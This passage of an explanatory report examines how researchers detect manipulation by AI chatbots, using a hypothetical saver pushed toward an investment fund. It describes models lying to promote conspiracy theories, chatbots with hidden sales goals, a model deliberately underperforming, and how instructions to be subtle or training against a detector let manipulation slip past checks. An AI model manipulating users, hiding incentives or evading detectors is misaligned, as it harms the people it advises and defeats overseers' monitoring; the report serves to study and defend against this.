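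The students who labelled the film dialogues reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.596. All three gave the same answer for 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues, so any two of them agreed about 82 percent of the time on average. Their disagreement limits what a detector can achieve, because a model can't be right about a dialogue that has no settled answer.

Wang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the dialogues for testing. On the test dialogues with unanimous labels, the best model, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained on dialogues outside the test set, was right 76.8 percent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, given instructions but no examples, was right 65.7 percent of the time. About 69 percent of these dialogues were manipulative, so answering "yes" every time would have been more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also flagged 312 of the 899 dialogues that all three students considered free of manipulation,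 and it tended to mistake swearing and general nastiness for manipulation.

Two later projects looked for more realistic material. *CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues, 2025) labelled 1,063 courtroom dialogues from the US Supreme Court and from staged television shows such as *The People's Court*. Its detector first infers what each speaker is trying to achieve, then divides the remaining work among several copies of a small model. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used 220 group conversations from *Survivor*, a show whose contestants have good reason to manipulate each other. Its method instructs a model to list what each person says and does before inferring their attitudes.

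| Study | Dialogues | Kappa between labellers | Best accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 4,000 from films | 0.60 | 77% | 69% |
| Sheshanarayana and colleagues | 1,063 from courtrooms | 0.68 | 73% | About 62% |
| Khanna and colleagues | 220 from reality television | 0.43 | 42%, for naming the techniques | Not comparable |

Naming the technique is much harder than detecting that something is wrong. The courtroom detector named it with about 26 percent accuracy. On *Survivor*, the new method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 27 to 42 percent, but the paper's scores call for some caution. It reports a precision (the share of flags that are right) of 0.31, a recall (the share of real cases found) of 0.20, and an F1 score (a kind of average of the two) of 0.37. An average can't be higher than both of the numbers it averages, so either the scores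 were calculated in different ways or the paper contains a mistake.

The models in these studies are old, and newer ones would probably do better on the clear cases, but not necessarily on the unclear ones. Khanna and colleagues' labellers found anger and shaming easy to identify but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. That makes sense, because whether a denial is manipulative depends on whether the speaker did what they are denying, which the transcript may not show. GPT-4 Turbo had similar trouble with the films. Its denial labels were right 18 percent of the time and its labels for playing the victim only 6 percent, partly because these labels are rare.

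People agree much better when the question is narrow. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025), two raters only had to decide whether a companion app's reply to a goodbye was manipulative, and alpha was between 0.91 and 1 for every app. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, asked people and a model judge whether a reply broke one particular rule. The judge agreed with the people 86.7 percent of the time (κ = 0.71) and the people agreed with each other 88.9 percent of the time (κ = 0.76), which suggests that a model can apply a clear rule about as consistently as people can.

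### Conversations with chatbots

Characters in films and contestants on *Survivor* don't talk much like a polite AI assistant, so Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025), in *ChatbotManip*, generated conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user on subjects from shopping to controversial opinions. They told the chatbot to use manipulation tactics, to persuade the user towards some goal, or just to be helpful. According to Shen and colleagues, the collection has 553 conversations, and manipulation often appeared even when the instructions seemed harmless.

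Including ordinary persuasion is useful. A month earlier, Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, had looked for a dataset with labels that separate rational persuasion from manipulation and found none. Most detectors learn to recognise techniques from a list rather than to make that distinction.

Some of the same researchers then studied a case close to the saver's. *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?* (Deol, Contro and Brandão, 2025) used 630 simulated conversations to study whether software can detect covert sales tactics, focusing on whether the user had asked for a product recommendation. This is sensible because a transcript normally shows whether somebody asked. But it wouldn't help the saver much, because someone who asks a chatbot what to do with £20,000 has asked for a recommendation, and the chatbot's hidden incentive affects which one they get.

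### The judge in the DeepMind study

Akbulut and colleagues included a few labelled examples in their model judge's instructions. To check the judge, they collected 499 chatbot replies from 271 conversations, some simulated and some from early versions of their experiments. Crowd workers supplied 5,401 labels, and experts and the research team added more. Across the eight cues, the crowd's labels average fewer than 1.5 per cue per reply.

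The judge classified 94.8 percent of the clear examples correctly, with a precision of 92.8 percent and a recall of 93.8 percent. Between two and five university professors had labelled these examples.

The researchers then built a harder test from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, using up to 100 for each cue. This set contained many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. Two people labelled each reply. Against their labels, the updated judge's accuracy was only 57.3 percent, and its precision was 69.9 percent.

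In a last check, experts labelled some of the hard replies. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople, which is slightly worse than chance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge has captured a more stable, if conservative, version of the cues than laypeople have. But 0.15 is also close to chance, and the sample was small. A simpler explanation is that there is little agreement between any of the raters on the hard cases. Any measure of agreement also tends to be low on a set of borderline cases, because the set leaves out the easy replies on which everyone would have agreed.

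We can't infer from either accuracy figure how often the judge was right about the experiments' own transcripts, because those transcripts mixed easy and hard replies in unknown proportions. The researchers had checked the judge only on conversations about public policy, so they counted cues only in those.

### When most flags are wrong

A detector's usefulness also depends on how rare manipulation is. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies and 8.8 percent of them contain a manipulative cue, the rate in the DeepMind judge's results for the chatbot that had only a hidden goal. Suppose also that a detector catches 80 percent of the manipulative replies and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest (both figures are invented).

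| | Cue present | No cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 91 | 161 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 821 | 839 |
| Total | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

More than half the flags are wrong, even though the detector makes fairly few mistakes on either manipulative or innocent replies. Innocent replies are so common that the 10 percent wrongly flagged outnumber the real cases. Counting flags would also give a manipulation rate of about 16 percent, nearly twice the true figure.

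To find suitable dialogues, Wang and colleagues first ran GPT-4 Turbo over a large archive of film scripts, most of which contained no manipulation. They checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and judged only 464 to be manipulative, a precision of 34 percent. In the finished test set, where manipulative dialogues outnumbered the others by more than two to one, the same model's precision was 79 percent. A detector's high score on a collection full of manipulation is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a company's ordinary chats.

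The DeepMind judge probably raises fewer false alarms than the imaginary detector. In simulated conversations where the researchers told the model only to help, the judge flagged 1.9 percent of replies, so it wrongly flagged at most that share. With that error rate, the illustration would have about 17 wrong flags instead of 91, and four flags in five would be right. The judge's real error rate may be higher, however, because replies that argue for something are harder to judge than helpful ones.

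A mediocre detector can still be useful for comparisons. If the imaginary detector were run on replies from two chatbots with true rates of 8.8 and 30.3 percent, it would flag about 16 and 31 percent. That understates the gap, but a developer would still learn which chatbot used more cues. A single flagged reply would be much weaker grounds for accusing a company.

### Whether AI hides persuasion better than people do

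Modzelewski and colleagues tested whether AI-written persuasion is harder for detectors to identify than human-written persuasion. They took persuasive texts by people from the news articles and diplomats' posts described above, and from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Four language models then produced new versions by paraphrasing each text, making its persuasion subtler, making its persuasion stronger, or writing a new persuasive text from a short factual summary. The resulting collection, Persuaficial, has about 65,000 texts in six languages.

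The same four models then served as detectors. They had to sort persuasive texts from non-persuasive ones, with equal numbers of each.

| AI version | Average change in F1 compared with human texts |
|---|---|
| Written from a summary | +9.75% |
| Stronger persuasion | +5.33% |
| Paraphrase | −0.67% |
| More subtle persuasion | −20.42% |

These figures are for English, and the pattern was the same in the other five languages. When a model writes persuasive text freely, it seems to overdo the obvious signs, which makes its texts easier to detect than human ones. But a short instruction to be subtle, which any company could add, considerably reduced the detectors' scores.

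The study didn't measure whether the subtle texts still changed anyone's mind. If making a text subtle also makes it less persuasive, part of the drop in detection is harmless, because the detectors were missing weaker persuasion. Two annotators did check a sample of 400 English texts from the collection and nearly always agreed that the texts were persuasive and followed the instructions. Only the persuasive texts had AI-written versions, so AI style may also have helped the detectors tell them apart from the non-persuasive texts. The detectors looked for persuasion of every kind, so a high score would not show that they could recognise manipulation specifically.

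### What the transcript leaves out

Suppose a chatbot tells the saver, "You could lose a third of this money in a single year." This is a fair warning if it refers to the fund, which once lost 35 percent, but a scare tactic if it refers to the insured account. The wording is the same, so a detector needs information about the two products to distinguish the warning from the scare tactic.

Applying Akbulut and colleagues' definitions of manipulation cues often requires knowledge of the relevant facts. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, and a promise counts as false only if it is very unlikely to come true. A language model can judge some of these cases well, such as a warning about the dangers of smoking, but it probably lacks information about how a particular fund performed last year.

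Other definitions avoid the problem because they don't depend on the facts, but they can then include legitimate statements. For example, creating doubt about the user's environment includes raising questions about the reliability of other people or the news media, whether or not the doubts are justified, so a chatbot that correctly warned someone about an unreliable website could match the definition. This may be why this cue made up a larger share of the cues the judge found when the model was only supposed to help.

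Selective truth can't be detected from any single sentence, because each one is true. The fund gained 19 percent last year, and its manager won two awards. A judge that read the whole conversation could detect that the chatbot never mentioned losses or asked when the saver needed the money, and a developer could give it a checklist of what financial advice should cover. This would catch crude omissions, but a chatbot could probably satisfy the checklist by adding that investments can go down as well as up. The judge would still have no information about the year the fund lost 35 percent.

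The transcript also leaves out the company's instructions to the chatbot. Two chatbots could recommend the same fund in the same words, one because the fund suited the customer and the other because the company running the chatbot wanted to sell it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that highlights suspicious language in a chatbot's replies and names a possible hidden incentive behind each highlighted passage, but the text alone can't confirm that incentive.

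Even correctly flagging a tactic doesn't show that it worked. Shen and colleagues applied the instructions from four earlier detection projects, including those behind the film and courtroom datasets, to their own conversations with real people. The results did not correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed.

Using a detector to improve a chatbot also makes the detector a less reliable measure of the chatbot's manipulation. In the illustration, suppose the developer deletes all 161 flagged replies. Of the 839 that remain, 18 contain a cue, so the rate falls from 8.8 percent to about 2. But the detector would flag none of these replies, because it can't find the cues that remain. If the developer then trained the chatbot on them, it could learn to manipulate people in ways the detector misses, much as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant did after filtered training. A second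 detector that wasn't used in training would give a fairer measure, provided that it didn't miss the same cues.

### The saver's messages under a detector

The table shows the verdicts that a judge looking for the eight DeepMind cues would probably reach on the saver's six messages. Nobody has run this test, so these are predictions based on the cues' definitions.

| Message | Flagged? | What the text doesn't show |
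|---|---|---|
| Fair comparison | Probably not | Whether the figures are right |
| One-sided facts | No | The fund's bad years |
| Invented statistic | Probably not | That the research doesn't exist |
| False urgency | Yes | Whether the fund really closes at midnight |
| Flattery | No | Whether the chatbot has any basis for the praise |
| Forty claims | No | How many are true and independent |

Even the judge's success with the deadline is partly luck, because the definition of "false urgency" covers pressuring someone by emphasising limited time, whether or not the deadline is real. The judge might therefore flag an honest adviser who warned a customer that a tax allowance was about to expire.

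Researchers could easily add flattery to the list of cues, but this would flag some sincere compliments by mistake. The invented statistic might occasionally count as a false promise, since it hints that the saver will be better off. A judge could also treat any figure without a named source as suspicious, but honest advisers leave out their sources too, and a chatbot that invents a figure can also invent a source for it.

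A simple program could count the forty claims, but the count wouldn't show whether they were independent. A judge could spot some of the repetition, but it would have more trouble noticing when claims with different figures all depend on the same good year for the stock market.

There is a small risk that a careless judge will mistake the fair comparison's mention of a 35 percent loss for an appeal to fear. The one-sided facts mention nothing unpleasant, so they don't carry this risk. If a company rewarded its chatbot for avoiding flags, the chatbot could therefore learn to leave out the worst year, which is the fact this saver most needs to know.

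## Tests that go beyond the text

If a chatbot never mentions the fund's worst year, the transcript contains nothing for a detector to flag. But researchers can tell savers what the chatbot is doing, change its hidden incentive, have it argue for the opposite conclusion, or let a second chatbot answer it, and compare the results. If they have access to the model, they can also examine its internal calculations. These tests all need more than a transcript, and each misses something.

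### Arguing for true and false conclusions

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it should help people who are right more than people who are wrong. He argued that logic can only prove true things when people do it right. A punch, by contrast, hurts just as much whoever throws it. Documentaries can also serve either side. A health agency can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos.

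Alexander claims this only for ideal conditions, in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and admits that these may never occur. Critics add that a method of persuasion can be asymmetric without favouring the truth. Television advertising favours people with money, and slow procedures favour people with free time. Alexander also writes about "good guys" when he seems to mean people who are right, and good people are often wrong. The critics are right about chatbots in particular. Making 25 factual claims in nine minutes favours the chatbot because it writes faster, whether or not it is right.

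We can measure how far a chatbot's persuasion favours the truth by subtracting one persuasive effect from another:

truth advantage = (effect when arguing for a true conclusion) − (effect when arguing for a false one)

To run the test, researchers choose questions with known answers, randomly assign the chatbot to argue for the right or wrong answer, and measure how far people move towards the answer it argues for. The truth advantage is how much further people move when the chatbot argues for the right answer than when it argues for the wrong one. If people respond to the quality of the reasons, the truth advantage should usually be positive, because true conclusions usually have better reasons behind them. If it is close to zero, whatever moved people was equally available to both sides.

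Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran this test in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a language model that argued for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false, so arguing against them usually meant arguing for the truth. The researchers didn't include a control group because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change among people who chatted about something else.

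The table shows how many points people moved in the direction the model argued for. The last column is the difference.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | +6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | +9.2 |
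| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |

The researchers allowed the models to lie in every row except the third. When allowed to lie, GPT-4o had no detectable truth advantage, while some of the other models were more persuasive when arguing for the truth and others when arguing against it. People also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5 in the first experiment), so they evidently weren't detecting the lies. When promoting a theory, Gemini made false claims 89 percent of the time and Claude 41 percent, yet Claude changed people's beliefs more.

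Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its false claims when promoting theories from 23 to 6 percent, and reduced its effect on belief by roughly two-thirds. Part of the smaller effect came from the roughly 15 percent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against it. Belief fell by 14 points on average in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it was still 64 percent as effective as the version that could lie, so a model can evidently mislead people quite well with mostly accurate claims.

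The size of the truth advantage also depends on what researchers measure. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. The share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard arguments against it, but rose by only 4 to 9 points after they heard arguments for it from Claude, Gemini or Grok. None of these increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they tell a researcher they believe.

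### A quiz with good and bad advice

Simply comparing how often people follow true and false advice can be very misleading, as a quiz experiment shows. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people answer ten two-choice questions. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers followed their advice.

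Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6 percent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7 percent of the time when it argued for a wrong one. This 43-point gap overstates the truth advantage, because people who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent of their answers right, so many quiz takers would have agreed with Claude's correct advice anyway.

| Persuader | Correct answers, good advice | Correct answers, bad advice | Effect of good advice | Effect of bad advice |
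|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% | – | – |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 7.8 points | 7.8 points |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 12.2 points | 15.1 points |

Claude's truth advantage was therefore −2.9 points, which could easily be due to chance, and the human persuaders' was zero.

The subtraction has its own bias, though, because only about 30 percent of answers were wrong to begin with, so good advice had less room to improve the results than bad advice had to worsen them. Claude's good advice removed about 41 percent of the errors people would otherwise have made (12.2 ÷ 29.8), while its bad advice turned about 22 percent of the correct answers wrong (15.1 ÷ 70.2). On this measure, people resisted the false advice somewhat. Researchers should report both the subtraction and these proportions when the starting accuracy is far from 50 percent.

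People also followed Claude's bad advice less often as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their willingness to follow its good advice didn't clearly change. Liu and colleagues found no such decline with human persuaders. When someone remained at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude less often afterwards (60.5 percent of the time instead of 72.6). The saver could test the chatbot in the same way, by asking it questions they already know the answers to, but whoever set it up to sell one fund has no reason to make it lie about anything else.

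The truth advantage can also be positive when much of the persuasion is non-rational. Suppose a chatbot's reasons move people 12 points towards true conclusions and 4 points towards false ones. If it starts flattering everyone and this adds 5 points in both cases, the effects become 17 and 9, but the truth advantage is still 8. To detect the flattery's effect, researchers have to compare the chatbot with and without it.

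The other main limitation is that somebody has to know the right answer, which rules out most philosophical questions and many political ones. For the saver's fund, researchers could compare people who need their money in three years with people investing for thirty. If a message sells the fund equally well to both groups, it isn't helping either group choose.

### Telling people what the chatbot is doing

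Researchers can test persuasion by telling a random half of the participants how the chatbot tries to persuade them and checking whether they change their minds as much as the others do. A false deadline stops working once the saver learns that it is false, but a fair comparison should keep working even if the saver learns exactly why the chatbot chose it. The test especially suits theories that define manipulation as hidden influence.

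*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment of this sort from October 2026. 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot was a Gemini model with a harmful hidden goal and a list of 17 manipulative tactics, taken from the PUPPET study. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labelled any reply that used a tactic, and these participants could open an explanation of it. The other 250 used an ordinary chat window.

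Participants without the warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's harmful goal on a 100-point scale, and those with the warnings moved 3.3 points. The warnings also reduced trust in the chatbot's intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7, but did not detectably change participants' confidence in their final beliefs.

This is a large effect, but it relied on information that ordinary users don't have. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and incentive to use, and the interface took its labels from this plan. The researchers had first tried to label the replies with a language model that was given only the text. Its labels hardly agreed with those of two human annotators (kappa between 0.01 and 0.11), and the annotators didn't agree very well with each other either (0.35 to 0.49). A company could give its chatbot's plans to an auditor, but one with a secret sales target probably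 wouldn't volunteer them.

The warnings removed 78 percent of the chatbot's effect, but we can't conclude that this share of the effect was non-rational. Nobody saw the warnings while talking to an honest chatbot, so we don't know how much they would have reduced the effect of good advice. A notice that a chatbot could be manipulative may make people distrust everything it says. It is also reasonable to trust an adviser less after learning that it has a hidden goal, even if its reasons looked sound.

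A better test would include an honest chatbot whose methods researchers also disclosed, in equally neutral words. If disclosure removed most of the manipulative chatbot's effect and little of the honest one's, we could attribute the difference to the methods. It would also help to disclose the methods after people had changed their minds. In this experiment the warnings appeared during the conversation, so they may have prevented persuasion rather than reversed it. At the end, the researchers told everyone about the hidden incentive and asked them to rate the advice again, but didn't ask about the belief again.

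Some manipulation works even after it is disclosed. Janice cancelled her holiday although she could see that her father was making her feel guilty. The paper also cites earlier research in which people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted after advisers disclosed a conflict of interest. A saver might follow a commission-paid adviser's recommendation to avoid seeming to accuse the adviser of dishonesty. If a change of mind disappears after disclosure, that is some evidence against the method, but the method could still be manipulative if the change survives.

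### Changing only the hidden incentive

Advice to the saver should depend on the saver's circumstances and the two products, not on which product earns the company more. Researchers can check whether the company's incentive affects the advice, and they don't need to recruit anyone to do it. They give the chatbot the same questions from the same simulated saver many times, change only the hidden incentive in its instructions, and compare the replies.

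Suppose they run 200 conversations with each of three sets of instructions. The first set contains no incentive, the second tells the chatbot to sell the fund, and the third tells it to keep money in the insured account. All the numbers here are invented.

| Share of conversations in which the chatbot | No incentive | Sell the fund | Promote the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the fund | 6% | 70% | 2% |
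| Mentions the 35 percent loss | 90% | 20% | 96% |
| Mentions the manager's awards | 12% | 84% | 4% |
| Asks when the saver needs the money | 88% | 30% | 90% |

When the incentive changes, the share of conversations in which the chatbot recommends the fund changes by 68 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7. Nothing else has changed, so the incentive must be responsible. The second and third rows show that it works by determining which statements about the fund the saver hears, though all of them may be true. A fact-checker or text detector would miss this because it would have only one version of the advice to examine.

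The researchers can then keep the incentive the same and change the saver. Suppose they tell the chatbot that the saver is investing for a pension in thirty years. With no incentive, the chatbot now recommends the fund in 80 percent of conversations instead of 6, a rise of 74 points. With instructions to sell, it recommends the fund in 86 percent instead of 70, a rise of only 16 points. The chatbot told to sell may be giving the pension saver good advice, but it would have given much the same advice to someone who needed the money in three years.

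This also helps with Gorin's politician, who gives good arguments only because they win votes. We can't see how she would argue if the polling were different, but we can rerun a chatbot with a different incentive. If its sound arguments then disappear, it was giving them because they served the original incentive. This lets us measure Klenk's idea of indifference in chatbots, though it is hard to apply to a person's private motives.

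Costello and colleagues' experiments are a crude version of this test, because the researchers told the same model to argue for or against the same kind of conspiracy theory. GPT-4o followed the instruction in 97 percent of conversations when told to argue for the theory, and in 99 percent when told to argue against it. GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21 percent of the conversations where it was told to. It argued against the theory in most of the others, and people's belief fell by 14 points. So GPT-5.2's arguments depended much less on the researchers' instructions. However, an instruction to argue for one side is more explicit than most sales incentives, and a model that refuses to promote conspiracy theories might still promote an investment fund.

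The test needs access to the chatbot's instructions, which outsiders usually don't have. It also works less well if the incentive comes from training. A trained preference for the company's products is harder to remove than a line of instructions, so researchers would have to compare the model with an earlier version or with one from another company, and those models would differ in many other ways too.

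A chatbot with no hidden incentive can also give poor advice, for example because it lacks information about pensions. If it invents statistics or flatters people just as often under every incentive, comparing the versions won't reveal the problem. The test measures how much the incentive affects the advice, so researchers still need human participants to find out whether the advice changes anyone's mind.

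### Adding an opponent

Researchers can test whether an argument depends on the listener not hearing the other side by measuring the listener's belief before the conversation, after it, and again after a second adviser has argued the other side. If a saver's rating rises from 34 to 48 and then falls to 37, only 3 of the 14 points gained remain, or about a fifth.

Debate between AI systems is the most ambitious form of this idea. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judge could see whether each quotation was genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor a debate. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. Making the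 debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. Wen and colleagues reported the opposite the same year for a single model arguing about a similar story, although later criticism of that experiment makes the comparison less clear.

Having an opponent may explain much of the difference. A debater arguing for a false answer has to persuade the judge while another debater points out the argument's flaws. But the judges also had verified quotations, and many disputes have no text that settles them. A saver listening to two chatbots quote conflicting stock market forecasts would be in a much worse position.

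The conspiracy experiments provide recent evidence that a second AI can undo false persuasion. After the model without safeguards had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and another copy of GPT-4o rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant was 49 percent sure that the government sprayed chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That rose to 99 percent after a conversation with a standard version of GPT-4o that supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10 percent after the correction.

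In the fourth experiment, the researchers also followed up the conversations in which models had argued against a theory, and those changes of mind survived the corrections. This is roughly what we would want from the test, since the corrections mostly undid false conclusions and left true ones in place.

However, the researchers had assigned the second AI to argue for the truth, and participants who had heard false claims also learned that the first AI had misled them. Hearing from two rival chatbots that both claim to be honest would be quite different. The corrections also left people less convinced than they had been at the start, whereas merely discarding the false evidence should have returned them to about their original rating. They may have learned something new from the rebuttal, or decided that a theory must be weak if an AI had to lie for it. Either response could be reasonable,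 but a sufficiently persuasive opponent would also make a good argument look bad.

Rebutting only false claims won't help against selective facts, as Costello and colleagues point out. To counter last year's gain, an opponent would have to cite the 35 percent loss, which it could do only with the fund's full record.

An AI opponent could answer forty claims in a few seconds, but the saver would then have to read forty claims and forty replies. They might just believe whichever chatbot seemed more confident. In the quiz experiment, Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than the human persuaders did, and people were more likely to follow persuaders who used such words often. This was only a correlation, so the words themselves may not have been responsible.

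### Reading the model's internal states

While a language model reads or writes, it represents each word fragment as long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate whether something is true of the text or the model, such as whether the model is lying. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

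probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a total of 1.5 gives about 82 percent. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, without changing the model.

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on conversations in which one person tries to persuade another. They used GPT-4o to write about 100 training examples for each category, ran them through a small Meta model, and recorded its activations. They then tested the probes on two other collections, one written by language models and one in which people asked each other to donate to charity.

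One probe often detected whether the persuasion had succeeded. It worked best around the middle of the human conversations, when people usually said whether they would donate. In the conversations written by language models, it separated successes from failures perfectly just before the end. A second probe distinguished appeals to logic, emotion and the speaker's credibility. Its results were closer to GPT-4.1 Nano's than the results from prompting the small model to classify the appeals. But a human annotator and GPT-4 agreed only weakly on these categories (κ = 0.33), so the researchers had no reliable standard for judging the probe. Probes for the listener's personality had mixed results.

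In one conversation, the listener clearly refused to donate, but the success probe's estimated probability of persuasion rose again when the two people said goodbye politely. The probe had apparently learned to associate friendliness with agreement.

Jaipersaud and colleagues didn't test their probes on manipulation or deception, which they suggest as subjects for future work. Their probes used the activations of a model processing a conversation it had not taken part in. Analysing a transcript this way takes little compute, but the probe has no access to anything the persuader left out. To detect a hidden incentive, researchers would need to examine the chatbot that has it.

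Research on lying comes closer to this. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on eight models that had hidden goals and denied them. It scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement, so guessing would score 50 percent. The probes scored between 90.4 and 99.7 percent on five of the models, but only 63 percent on one that deliberately underperformed at mathematics. An auditor could perhaps ask the saver's chatbot whether it had a sales target and use a probe to assess any denial.

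A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a probe will catch most lies in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified information with an AUC of 97.9 percent. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral steps, the probe caught 56.8 percent of an AI agent's falsifications. When the researchers lowered the false alarm rate to 1 percent, it caught only 18.9 percent. A company with millions of conversations would want very few false alarms and might miss most of the lies as a result. This probe, too, used the activations of a different model from the one that wrote the text.

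Deception may also be too varied for one probe to detect. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), researchers built a separate probe for each of 16 types of deception. Only eight of the probes ranked among the three best at detecting their own type. Several types were easy for many of the probes to detect, which suggests that the probes partly picked up a general sign of deceptive intent. That sign might help catch a chatbot that plans to mislead the saver in a new way, but it would be less useful against one that has learned from sales figures to mention awards and leave out losses, if nothing in its activations represents this as deception.

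Probes have two further limits in the saver's case. The company controls the model, so a saver or a journalist can't run the test without the company's cooperation. A probe also measures only the chatbot, so it doesn't show how the conversation affected the saver. The saver might ignore a lie, but move all their money because of an invented statistic that the chatbot passed on sincerely.

### The saver's messages under five tests

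Nobody has run these tests on the saver's six messages, so the table gives the likely results. For the first test, researchers would send the same kind of message to savers who should buy the fund and savers who shouldn't, and check whether it worked equally well on both groups.

| Message | True and false conclusions | Disclosure | Incentive swap | Opponent | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair comparison | Passes | Passes | Caught if the chatbot uses it only when it sells | Passes | Passes |
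| One-sided facts | Caught | Caught if the saver learns that facts are missing | Caught | Caught if the opponent has the fund's record | Probably missed |
| Invented statistic | Caught | Caught | Caught if it changes with the incentive | Caught if the opponent looks it up | Perhaps caught |
| False urgency | Caught | Caught | Caught if it changes with the incentive | Caught if the opponent checks the closing date | Perhaps caught |
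| Flattery | Caught if it works | Perhaps caught | Caught if it changes with the incentive | Probably missed | Unknown |
| Forty claims | Caught if quantity persuades | Perhaps caught | Caught if the selection changes | Perhaps caught | Probably missed if the claims are true |
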